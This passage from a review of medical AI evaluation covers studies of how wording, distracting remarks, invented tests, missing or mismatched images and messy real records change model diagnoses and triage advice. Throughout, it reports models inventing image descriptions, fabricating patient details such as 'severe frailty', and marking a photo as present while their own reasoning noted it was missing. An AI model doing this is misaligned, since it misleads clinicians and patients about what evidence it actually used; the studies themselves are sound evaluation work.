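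In these models, a low confidence score was a poor warning that an answer depended on the wording. The average change in confidence was almost unrelated to how often the answer changed on one question set, and only modestly related on the other. A model could change its diagnosis and stay just as confident, or keep its diagnosis while its confidence fell. Mistral 7B's confidence averaged 91% on questions from MedQA, but it got 38% of them right.

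These are small models, which the team had also compressed to save memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, compression raised worst-case instability on one question set from 12% to 20%. A developer who tests the full model but releases a compressed one could underestimate its instability.

### A reassuring friend and a missing blood test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked it how urgently invented patients needed care, as reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They put each version in 16 contexts, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether something such as cost or transport made care hard to reach, and whether a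 friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. This gave 960 responses, each on a four-level scale from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department now".

A typical comment was "My friend said it's nothing serious". In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two levels, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a comment (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). Of the 32 recommendations that shifted with a comment, 30 were still at a level the doctors accepted. Comments had no significant effect in clear-cut cases.

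The team ran each condition only once, so it could not directly measure how often the same prompt would produce a different answer. But the responses to messages without a comment provide a rough baseline, because they had the same random variation. Differences between small groups are harder to interpret. One patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. When the message included laboratory results, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in four of eight versions with a Black patient and one of eight with a white patient. Across all the clear-cut cases, the gap between Black and white patients was 2.7 percentage points, which is compatible with chance.

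Leaving out test results had a larger effect than the friend's comment, lowering overall accuracy from 77.9% to 54.6%. Most of the extra errors involved patients who could safely have stayed at home. ChatGPT Health told 95% of these patients to see a doctor when it had no test results, compared with 34% when it had them. For a sore throat, it always advised staying at home when given a negative test for streptococcus bacteria and a normal white blood cell count, but usually advised seeing a doctor without those results.

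Some of these "errors" are reasonable. The researchers removed the results without changing which answer counted as correct, but a patient without a negative test has more reason to see a doctor. Missing information should often make advice more cautious or lead to a question. If the invented patient forgot to mention her new tablet, the best reply would probably ask what medicines she takes, but the test's instructions did not allow questions.

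When a patient described suicidal thoughts and had considered a method, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions without laboratory results, but in none of the 16 versions that added normal results. This result is harder to defend, because normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Across seven such scenarios, each with and without findings, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions.

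### How much of the triage result came from the answer format?

The test's most widely reported result was that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 responses about just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The tool underestimated the urgency in 33 of them, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. It did not underestimate the urgency in any of the 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, which included stroke and meningitis.

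Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran the 60 basic vignettes on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the format of the question and answer. With the original instructions, the models underestimated the urgency of the same four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When they kept the patient's voice but required a one-letter answer, it was 21%.

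Every response behind the 50% figure told the patient to get care that day. Many added that the patient should go to the emergency department if, for example, their glucose was high or they couldn't check it. The scale had no level for "today, or immediately if", so the language models that marked the answers recorded these conditional answers as "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of all the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% of the answers asked the patient a question. A single-message test treats these replies as final, although a real patient could answer.

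This makes the 52% figure a less reliable estimate of how often the tool endangers people. It doesn't explain the findings about the friend's comment or the missing banner, because the answer format was the same with and without them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through a programming interface, rather than ChatGPT Health itself, which used a smaller OpenAI model.

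### Parrots, zodiac signs and other distractions

Patients also mention things unrelated to their illness. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) introduced a test called MedDistractQA, which adds such remarks to exam questions from MedQA. A language model takes a medical term from one of the wrong answers and puts it in a harmless sentence, such as "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer" or a remark that an aunt's fish had a heart attack. The correct answer stays the same, but the added term hints at a wrong one.

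*Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) reports a similar test with 2,904 neurosurgery questions. All 28 models became less accurate, by up to 20.4%.

In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) measured how much more harm distractions do when they are chosen to mislead. For each question, a large open model from OpenAI wrote up to 24 candidate sentences, each aimed at a particular wrong answer, and the researchers kept the one that most strongly misled that same model. The accuracy of nine other open models fell by 7 to 13 percentage points on the ordinary MedDistractQA questions and by roughly 20 to 30 on the targeted ones. Because the targeted sentences were selected to cause errors, the larger drop is not an estimate of the effect of typical remarks.

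In one case the correct answer was smudge cells, a sign of a type of leukaemia, but Llama 3.1 8B chose teardrop cells after the researchers added a sentence saying that the patient's aunt had a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. When the model reasoned in writing, it called the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information changed accuracy on the targeted questions by half a percentage point or less. Qwen3-8B did better when it reasoned at length, but its accuracy still fell from 77.5% to 57.0%.

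The researchers then tried to remove the distraction's effect inside the model. Their method blocks each sentence in turn, so that it cannot affect how the model processes later text, and finds the one that most affects the answer. That sentence could be about the parrot or the most important symptom, so the method blocks it permanently only if the model's internal representation of it is unusually unlike that of the rest of the case. This recovered 17 to 23 points on the targeted questions but lowered scores by about 2 points on questions with no distraction.

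Filtering out details that seem irrelevant does little harm on exam questions, where nearly every sentence belongs to one tidy case, but a patient's history is less tidy. If a patient mentions that her neighbour has just had Lyme disease, the remark may matter even though it is about somebody else, because tick bites spread the disease and she may walk in the same woods. A detail that seems not to fit the rest of a case is sometimes the clue to a rare diagnosis, and a filter tuned on exam questions could remove it.

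### Tests and diseases that don't exist

A false detail can enter a record through a typing error, a misheard word or another AI system. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to such details. They wrote 300 short clinical cases as prompts, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives the examples "serum neurostatin", a blood test that doesn't exist, and "cardiac spiral sign".

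Six models repeated or elaborated on an invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Adding a one-line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate reduced the average from 66% to 44%, a drop of about a third, according to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*.

Few patients will invent a blood test, so the rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. The experiment is more useful as a test of how models handle names they have never seen. A real drug approved last month may be just as unfamiliar to a model as the invented "serum neurostatin". The model should say it doesn't recognise either name, then ask what it is or look it up. A model that confidently explains an invented test will probably also invent an explanation for a new drug.

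A made-up detail also does more harm in some answers than in others. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested five models on orthodontics, including 45 questions about things that don't exist. They point out that the usual hallucination rates count a fabricated citation the same as a fabricated treatment protocol, although acting on each would lead a clinician to do very different things. An answer that repeats "serum neurostatin" but still identifies the right disease is a smaller problem than one that changes the treatment because of it.

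False advice is harder to detect when it uses only familiar medical terms, because a program can't catch it by looking up unfamiliar names and would have to check whether the advice suits the patient. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study that tested nine models with more than a million prompts. Some prompts contained a real hospital discharge summary with one fabricated recommendation added, and others contained health myths from Reddit. The models could repeat false claims from both sources.

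### Results from newer models

Much of the evidence on wording comes from models that companies have since replaced. The nine-alteration study and MedPerturb used GPT-4 and Llama 3. The comparison with experienced physicians appeared in September 2026 but used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The semantic-stability and distraction studies, also from 2026, tested open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

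Newer models seem less sensitive to ordinary rewording, at least on average. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested the chatbots on messages that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in the role of patients, then on messages that GPT-5.4 wrote. Their average accuracy differed by only 0.8 percentage points, and results were very similar across three repeat runs. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, six recent models scored 81.8% on the original triage cases and 84.4% on patient-style versions with a one-letter answer, although the two prompts differed in other ways too. These averages don't show how many patients would have received different advice, because improvements on some cases can cancel out new errors on others.

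Context still matters for some of the newer models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave two models the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis cases in all 16 contexts, keeping the medical facts of each case the same. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 asthma versions and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis versions, and its advice varied most when a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms.

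Contradictory information can also mislead a recent model. When Shen and colleagues added it to 40 cases, GPT-5 changed from a correct judgement to an incorrect one in nine. In five of those nine, the other three leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max) all remained correct. All four models were equally good at recognising which problems were urgent, and altered narratives rarely changed those judgements.

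None of these newer studies repeats the 2025 test of typing errors, capitals and extra spaces with the same repeat-run baseline. The gap between women and men also needs retesting. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference by sex in ChatGPT Health, but their study was too small to rule out a clinically important one.

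## Do models combine images with text, or lean on one of them?

Most of the wording experiments used text alone, but the invented patient also sent a photo of her rash. A program could give the same answer whether it based its diagnosis on both the photo and her message or almost entirely on the message.

### How a program joins an image to text

*Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Alfattni, 2026) describes several ways to combine images with other data. In early fusion, the numbers that describe the image and the text go into one list, and a single model makes a prediction from it. In late fusion, separate models handle the image and the text, and the software combines their predictions. A late-fusion system can sometimes work without an image, but it can fail to detect relationships between the image and the text, such as a rash that matters mainly because the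 patient has just started a drug. In intermediate fusion, the image and text affect each other inside the model.

Generative models such as MedGemma use a form of intermediate fusion, with image and text tokens in one sequence. Each layer of the model updates a token with a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it, a step known as attention:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1$$

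Here $v_j$ is the information from token $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is its weight in the update of token $i$. The model recalculates the weights for every input, so the words "new water tablet" can change how much the photo contributes. The design sets no minimum weight for image tokens, so their weights can all be close to zero, in which case the photo has almost no effect.

### Why training can reward ignoring the image

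During training, a model receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and the training software adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked out how much a model gains from using the image. If $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer $A$, the gain is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

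where $Q$ is the question and $V$ is the image. The gain is small whenever the question gives the answer away.

Suppose 95% of the training questions that ask "Is there a fracture?" have the answer "yes", because people mostly ask when there is something to see. A model that ignores the X-ray and gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average cross-entropy loss of only 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split and it gave each a probability of 50%. Learning to read the X-ray perfectly therefore reduces the loss by less than a third as much when 95% of the answers are "yes".

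The usual training data also pair every question with its correct image, so models aren't trained to point out missing or mismatched ones. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only on questions with their correct images. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 49% to 56%. But when given a blank or wrong image, it answered as if the image were the right one 96% of the time, up from 45% before fine-tuning.

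Ordinary use produces at least four situations that this kind of training leaves out:

- The photo is missing because the upload failed or the patient forgot to attach it.
- The photo is too dark or blurred to show the rash.
- The photo shows somebody else's skin.
- The photo conflicts with the history, for example by showing harmless spots when the message suggests a drug reaction.

### Six stress tests

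Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress-tested six models in *The Illusion of Readiness*. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question had a short case description and at least one image.

The researchers first removed the images from 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions. They then did the same with 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said nobody could answer without the images. The text of such a question might only ask for the diagnosis, and random guessing would score 20%. The table gives accuracy with the images, then without them. It omits the sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly even with images.

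| Model | NEJM | JAMA | NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% → 66.5% | 80.5% → 78.4% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored below chance on the last set because it usually refused to answer without the image, which was the right response but was marked wrong. The other four models scored well above chance without the image they needed, so they must have found clues elsewhere or memorized the questions.

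Shuffling the answer options had a modest effect. Without images, GPT-5 got 10 fewer of the 175 questions right and o3 got 11 fewer, while o4-mini's score did not change. With images, GPT-5 got 8 more right. The order should not matter in either condition, so much of the change may be chance.

Replacing up to four of the wrong options with unrelated answers from other questions had a much larger effect. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the rate expected from random guessing. With images it rose to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out. The original wrong options had evidently been helping the model guess. Question writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the set of options can hint at the right answer. A familiar set may also trigger a memorised answer.

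A variant of the test replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which would have been a reasonable choice without the image. But three of the four models that did not routinely refuse gained 5 to 9 percentage points in accuracy, so they were mostly treating "Unknown" as an option to eliminate.

Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the original images to 51.7% with the new ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers interpret this as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers. However, a model that ignored the image would give the same answer both times, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, which means it changed its answer correctly in many cases. The researchers also acknowledge that the new images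 may have been harder to read.

In the last test, the researchers asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions. This lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The researchers also found correct answers that the models had justified with made-up visual details. A convincing description of a rash is therefore weak evidence that a model used the photo.

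### Describing images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, on subjects from chest X-rays to licence plates, and put them to models without attaching any images. They call a response a "mirage" if it describes the non-existent image without expressing doubt, and the "mirage rate" is the share of questions that produce one. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged mirage rates above 60%. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

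Models flagged the missing image more often on public chat websites than through the interfaces developers use. This protection largely disappeared when the message included the line "Number of attachments: 1", which a hospital's software might well send after a failed upload. With a similar line in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro gave diagnoses for missing skin photos, heart tracings and scans. It reported disease more often than normal results, and its most common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

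The researchers also measured how much of a model's test performance survived without images:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

Asadi and colleagues found that four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when images were removed from six benchmarks, three of them medical. For every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 44% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images and 61.5% with them, a gain of about 18 points.

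Other figures in the same paper do not fit the claim about every pair. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 32% of the MicroVQA questions without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them, a gain of 37 points. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

The mirage score also includes lucky guesses. The medical benchmark VQA-RAD uses yes/no questions, so a model that scored 70% with images could guess at random without them and still get a mirage score of about 71%. A high mirage score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of whether the model normally uses the image.

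Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking for its best guess lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks tested. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model can exploit hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it has an image, but does not use them when openly guessing. This remains a hypothesis because they did not examine the model's internal workings.

Later models still answer without a valid image, but how often they do so depends heavily on the prompt. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, gave 14 models questions with the right image, a wrong image or a blank one. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty on about 76% of the blank and wrong images, and GPT-5.4 on about 97%. When the prompt asked the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted about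 15% and GPT-5.4 about 24%. The plain-prompt figures are probably too high, because they can include answers that correctly described the wrong image.

*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports a much lower rate. When a Carnegie Mellon student left out the medical image, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases, based on assumptions about the patient's demographic group.

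Even when a model's reasoning mentions that the image is missing, that information may not reach the doctor. *Hearsay* (2026) covers 11,700 responses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, in which the models had to fill in fields and explain their reasoning. For one patient profile, Claude entered a skin diagnosis in 94 of 100 runs without a photo, and its reasoning mentioned the missing image in 62 of those 94. But it marked the "image present" field as true in all 100 runs, so software that checked only that field would not have detected the missing photo in any of them.

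### What the scores reveal about the benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On a held-out test set, the model beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The small model had practised on 100,000 questions of the same type, and the test questions shared patterns with them that gave away many of the answers. A radiologist who looked carefully at each X-ray got no benefit from those patterns, so the result doesn't mean that the small model was better at diagnosing chest disease. It is a serious criticism of the benchmark, because a model can score highly without any ability to read an X-ray. The multimodal models may have used the images, but their scores on this benchmark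 can't prove that they did.

Benchmarks also differ in how much they depend on images. Clinicians who rated several of them for Gu and colleagues judged that the JAMA questions needed considerable reasoning but that most could be solved from the text. This fits the small losses in performance when the researchers removed the images.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA was 61.5% on the full set and 15.4% on the remaining questions.

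Those figures exaggerate the problem. On five-option questions, three models guessing independently would between them get

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

of the questions right at least once, so the method deletes many questions that give nothing away. It also keeps the questions whose text points to a wrong answer, which helps explain how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% guessing rate. The researchers themselves recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

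### When a history helps

Adding a patient's history to an image can greatly raise accuracy. *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy* (Asiri, Ishaqui and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on 138 images from a medical textbook's collection of visual cases. The chatbots received each image alone, then with the book's brief history, which occasionally included laboratory clues.

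| Model | Image only | Image and history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.4% | 75.4% |

The researchers did not test the history without the image. If DeepSeek could have reached 75% from the history alone, the image contributed nothing to its final score. Alfattni argues that a convincing study needs results for the image alone, the other data alone and the combination, all on the same patients. The models may also have seen the textbook cases in training.

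Health Imaging's *Prompts matter* describes a test of GPT-4V, an early multimodal model, on brain MRI scans. The model was most accurate, at 69%, when it received the scan with annotations, the medical history and a written description of the findings. The description and the history contributed most to that accuracy, but the description already contained much of what the model would otherwise have had to find in the scan.

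Gu and colleagues partly filled this gap by starting with the text and measuring what the image added. On the full set of NEJM questions, adding the image raised GPT-5's score by 13 points. Together, these results suggest that the models use both text and images, and that each can help. How much the image adds depends on how much the text already reveals.

### When the image and the text disagree

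Conflicting inputs show which source a model follows. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,000 chest X-rays with accompanying text and asked whether each patient's X-ray was abnormal. It then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient who had the opposite result.

With the wrong text, accuracy fell from 83% to 18% for GPT-5 and from 83% to 17% for Gemini 3 Pro. With the wrong X-ray and the original text, both models still gave the original patient's answer 82% of the time. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

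The models followed the text almost completely, but this was not necessarily a bad bet. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time from the image alone and 83% from the text alone. In odds, that is about 2 to 1 for the image and 4.9 to 1 for the text. If the two sources are independent and disagree, the text is more likely to be right by

$$\frac{4.9}{2} \approx 2.4 \text{ to } 1$$

A program that weighed the image and the text correctly would therefore follow the text every time, and would score about 17% when somebody had swapped the text. The text in this study also came from radiology reports, which can state the answer outright. The models could only answer yes or no, so they could not flag a mismatch between the report and the X-ray that a cautious reader would have noticed.

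The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, lost only 1 or 2 points when the researchers added five irrelevant or contradictory earlier reports, while the much smaller MedGemma 1.5 fell from 85% to 71%.

A small experiment shows the same reliance on text even when the abnormality is outlined on the image. Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, gave a 1-billion-parameter eye model 100 outlined retinal photos and had it choose between bleeding and drusen, which are yellow deposits. Accuracy was 75% with the outline alone, 85% with a correct written hint and 46% with a false one. Asking the model to describe the abnormality step by step lowered accuracy with the false hint to 36%.

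Current models can also misread one image because of another. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 real chest X-rays with AI-generated photos of the outside of the body. In each set, one photo showed a sign of the same disease as the X-ray, such as chickenpox blisters with chickenpox pneumonia. The other showed the same person with a similar-looking but unrelated finding, such as ordinary acne. The table compares errors in describing the photo with and without the X-ray present.

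| Model | Missed a sign in the matching photo | Invented a sign in the unrelated photo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.5% → 12.5% | 25.0% → 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.0% → 2.5% | 37.5% → 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.5% → 2.5% | 35.0% → 45.0% |

The extra context made the models better at finding real signs but also more likely to report signs that weren't there. In the chickenpox case, Claude Fable 5.1 correctly described the acne as having no blisters when it had only the photo, but reported blisters at different stages when it also had the X-ray. The increase in false signs was statistically significant for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but not for Gemini 4 Argon.

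The researchers chose unrelated findings that looked like the real signs, so these error rates don't estimate how often models would err on everyday photos. Doctors also use other findings to interpret ambiguous images, and the evaluation did not test doctors. Even so, a model that changes its description of the photo to fit the rest of the case removes the evidence a doctor would need to notice that the two conflict.

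Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, digitally erased abnormalities such as polyps from 219 medical images and left the rest of each image intact. Nine commercial models found 83% to 89% of the abnormalities in the originals and still reported them on 41% to 62% of the erased versions. The lower rate shows that the models did respond to the change. They reported no abnormalities on blank images, so a model can pass a blank-image test and still rely on the surroundings of an abnormality or on the question itself.

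Erasing an abnormality from an image can leave traces. Specialists examined 36 of the erased images and judged that 20 showed no abnormality, but the models still reported one on 43% of those 20.

### Checking the answer against one given without the image

Asadi and colleagues recommend running each question again without the image and comparing the two answers. If the answers match, the model may not have used the image. They report that a companion study tested a system of heart-imaging models with this kind of comparison and other cross-checks. The individual models produced mirages, but the system as a whole produced none and kept its diagnostic accuracy.

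Comparing a program's answers with and without an image is harder to interpret when the text already supports the right diagnosis. For the invented patient, a program could correctly rank the water tablet first with or without the photo. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the same comparison in research, but treats it only as indirect evidence, because the output alone can't show whether a model used an image it received.

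Training can also help. Ahmed and colleagues retrained small open models on blank and wrong images, with refusal as the correct answer. In the model they studied most, the rate of answers that treated a blank image as valid fell from 74% to 0.4%. When the model was given a wrong image of the same type, such as a different chest X-ray, the rate fell only from 38% to 24%. The retrained model also refused 15% of valid images, up from 3%.

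If the hypothetical patient's photo fails to upload, the program may have no information about the rash, because her message doesn't mention it. If the model's input still includes a note that a photo is attached, the model may generate a description of a rash it has no image of. That description would probably fit her message, perhaps as a reaction to the new tablet, so her doctor would have little reason to question it. Ordinary code can prevent this by checking that the file has arrived before the model runs.

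A photo of somebody else's rash, attached by mistake, is harder to catch. A close-up of a forearm seldom shows whose it is, and checking whether the photo's content matches the text may not help. Miah and colleagues' automatic measure of whether an image fits a question did no better than chance when the wrong image was another chest X-ray. The software would need to check the photo against the patient's record, or show it to the patient and ask whether it is hers.

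Even with the right photo, the program could describe harmless spots as a drug rash because the patient's message mentions a new tablet. A developer could have the program describe the photo before it receives the message, then again afterwards. If blisters appear only in the second description, a doctor should look at the photo, though the second description may be correct.

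## How do models perform on real records and with real patients?

Most of the test cases so far came from exam questions, journals or researchers, and whoever wrote them usually chose each detail with the answer in mind. A real record may hold several letters, scan reports and hundreds of laboratory results, most of them irrelevant to the current problem. A patient may not mention her water tablet because she doesn't think of it as a medicine.

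### Emergency records in a different order

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain between 2008 and 2019. Every patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The team tested Meta's Llama 2 and four models derived from it, each with 70 billion parameters. Privacy terms barred them from sending the records to OpenAI or Google, so they could not test GPT-4.

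On 80 of these patients, with all the information supplied at once, the models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 percentage points below that of four hospital doctors. Three of the models then worked through all 2,400 cases, starting from the patient's history and requesting examinations and tests themselves. Their accuracy was 45.5% to 54.9%, 11 to 13 percentage points lower than when they received everything at the start.

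The researchers also tested the same records with the physical examination, laboratory results and scan reports in different orders, always after the history. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18 points between orders. The best order depended on the disease and the model, so a doctor would have had to guess the diagnosis before choosing the order.

Extra information often lowered accuracy. Llama 2 Chat scored 21.6 points higher on pancreatitis with only the history and laboratory results than with the full record, and 18.5 points higher on cholecystitis with only the history and scan reports. A doctor would already have to suspect the disease to pick the most useful test.

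The models also made more basic errors. When the researchers gave them a laboratory result with its normal range and asked whether it was low, normal or high, Llama 2 Chat recognised 26.5% of the low results and the best of the three models recognised 70.2%. A model that makes such errors could have classified the invented patient's sodium of 121 as normal, even with the normal range of 135 to 145 printed beside it.

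These models are several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence about current products. In the 2026 *Science* study described earlier, o1-preview did better than doctors on real emergency records. The reordering test is still useful because a hospital can repeat it on its own records with any model. Like other perturbation tests, it doesn't require confirmed diagnoses.

### Original reports and prepared summaries

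*Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from a heart centre in Berlin, tested how much models benefit when doctors tidy the record first. It covered 80 patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. A team of specialists had recommended open surgery for 24 patients and a new valve inserted through a catheter for the other 56. The models chose between the same two treatments, so the study concerns treatment decisions rather than diagnosis.

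Each model received either the original reports (the two latest discharge letters and the results of three heart examinations) or a short summary that physicians had written from a template. The researchers tried both versions with and without a summary of the treatment guidelines, and ran each prompt ten times.

They measured agreement with the specialists using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

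$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of patients on whom the model and the specialists agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every patient. A model that recommended the catheter for everyone would agree with the specialists on 70% of patients, but its kappa would be 0 because chance agreement would also be 70%.

With the original reports, kappa ranged from −0.47 to 0.22, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. With summaries and guidelines, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.63. Adding the guidelines to the original reports raised DeepSeek-R1's kappa to 0.40 but made little difference to the other models, so lack of access to the guidelines doesn't explain most of the poor results.

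When given a long record, a model can support its recommendation with a convincing but false reason. For example, Google's PaLM 2 recommended the catheter procedure for a 56-year-old man with low surgical risk and no other serious illnesses, citing "severe frailty" and previous heart surgery, both of which it had made up.

The summaries may have helped by adding facts as well as by removing clutter. Their template followed the record of the specialists' meeting, which includes items such as surgical risk scores, and the models that read the original reports did not receive that record. The reports may also have been harder for the models because they were in German, and most of the models had trained mainly on English text.

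The template completed by a physician turned the free text into almost a structured form. Using the completed template, a simple program that followed the guideline flowchart did as well as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 with summaries and guidelines, and better than every model working from the original reports. Roeschl and colleagues suggest using a language model to extract the facts and a conventional program to make the decision, as in the preliminary work with DXplain, but they did not test this.

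### From a written case to a conversation

Clinicians usually get a patient's account by asking questions. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, used a method called CRAFT-MD to turn 2,000 written cases into conversations with simulated patients. A separate language model graded the diagnoses, and medical experts checked a sample of the conversations.

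The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with and without four possible diagnoses to choose from.

| What GPT-4 received | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| The full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation in which it could ask questions | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Only the patient's opening description | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A one-paragraph summary of the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

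With four answer options, GPT-4's accuracy fell 19.3 points when a conversation replaced the written case. Rewriting the conversation as a single paragraph recovered only 4.2 of those points, so having the facts scattered over many messages was a fairly small part of the problem. Most of the rest probably came from facts that never came up, since the simulated patient had the whole case and could have answered more questions. Harvard Medical School reports that the models in this research often failed to ask the right questions and missed critical information.

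The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because a written case can include examination findings that a patient would struggle to describe. A doctor limited to the same chat would probably be somewhat less accurate too.

GPT-4 scored 33 points lower without the answer options, even when it had the full case. A score on a four-option exam can therefore greatly overstate how well a model will do with a patient's message, which has no options to choose from.

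GPT-3.5 and two small open models also scored 8 to 21 points lower in conversation. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the method to neurosurgery exam questions and also found that accuracy fell. All the models in the study in the table are old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

### The Oxford trial

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford that used real people instead of simulated patients. The trial had 1,298 participants in the UK, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, which quotes 404 Media. The researchers assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they liked.

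Participants read a medical scenario written by doctors, such as one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They then had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, for example whether to see a family doctor or go to hospital.

When researchers typed the full scenarios into the chatbots, the models identified the condition in 94% of cases, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). People using the same chatbots identified it in about 34% of cases. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that these users chose the right action in less than 44% of cases. Neither result was better than the control group's.

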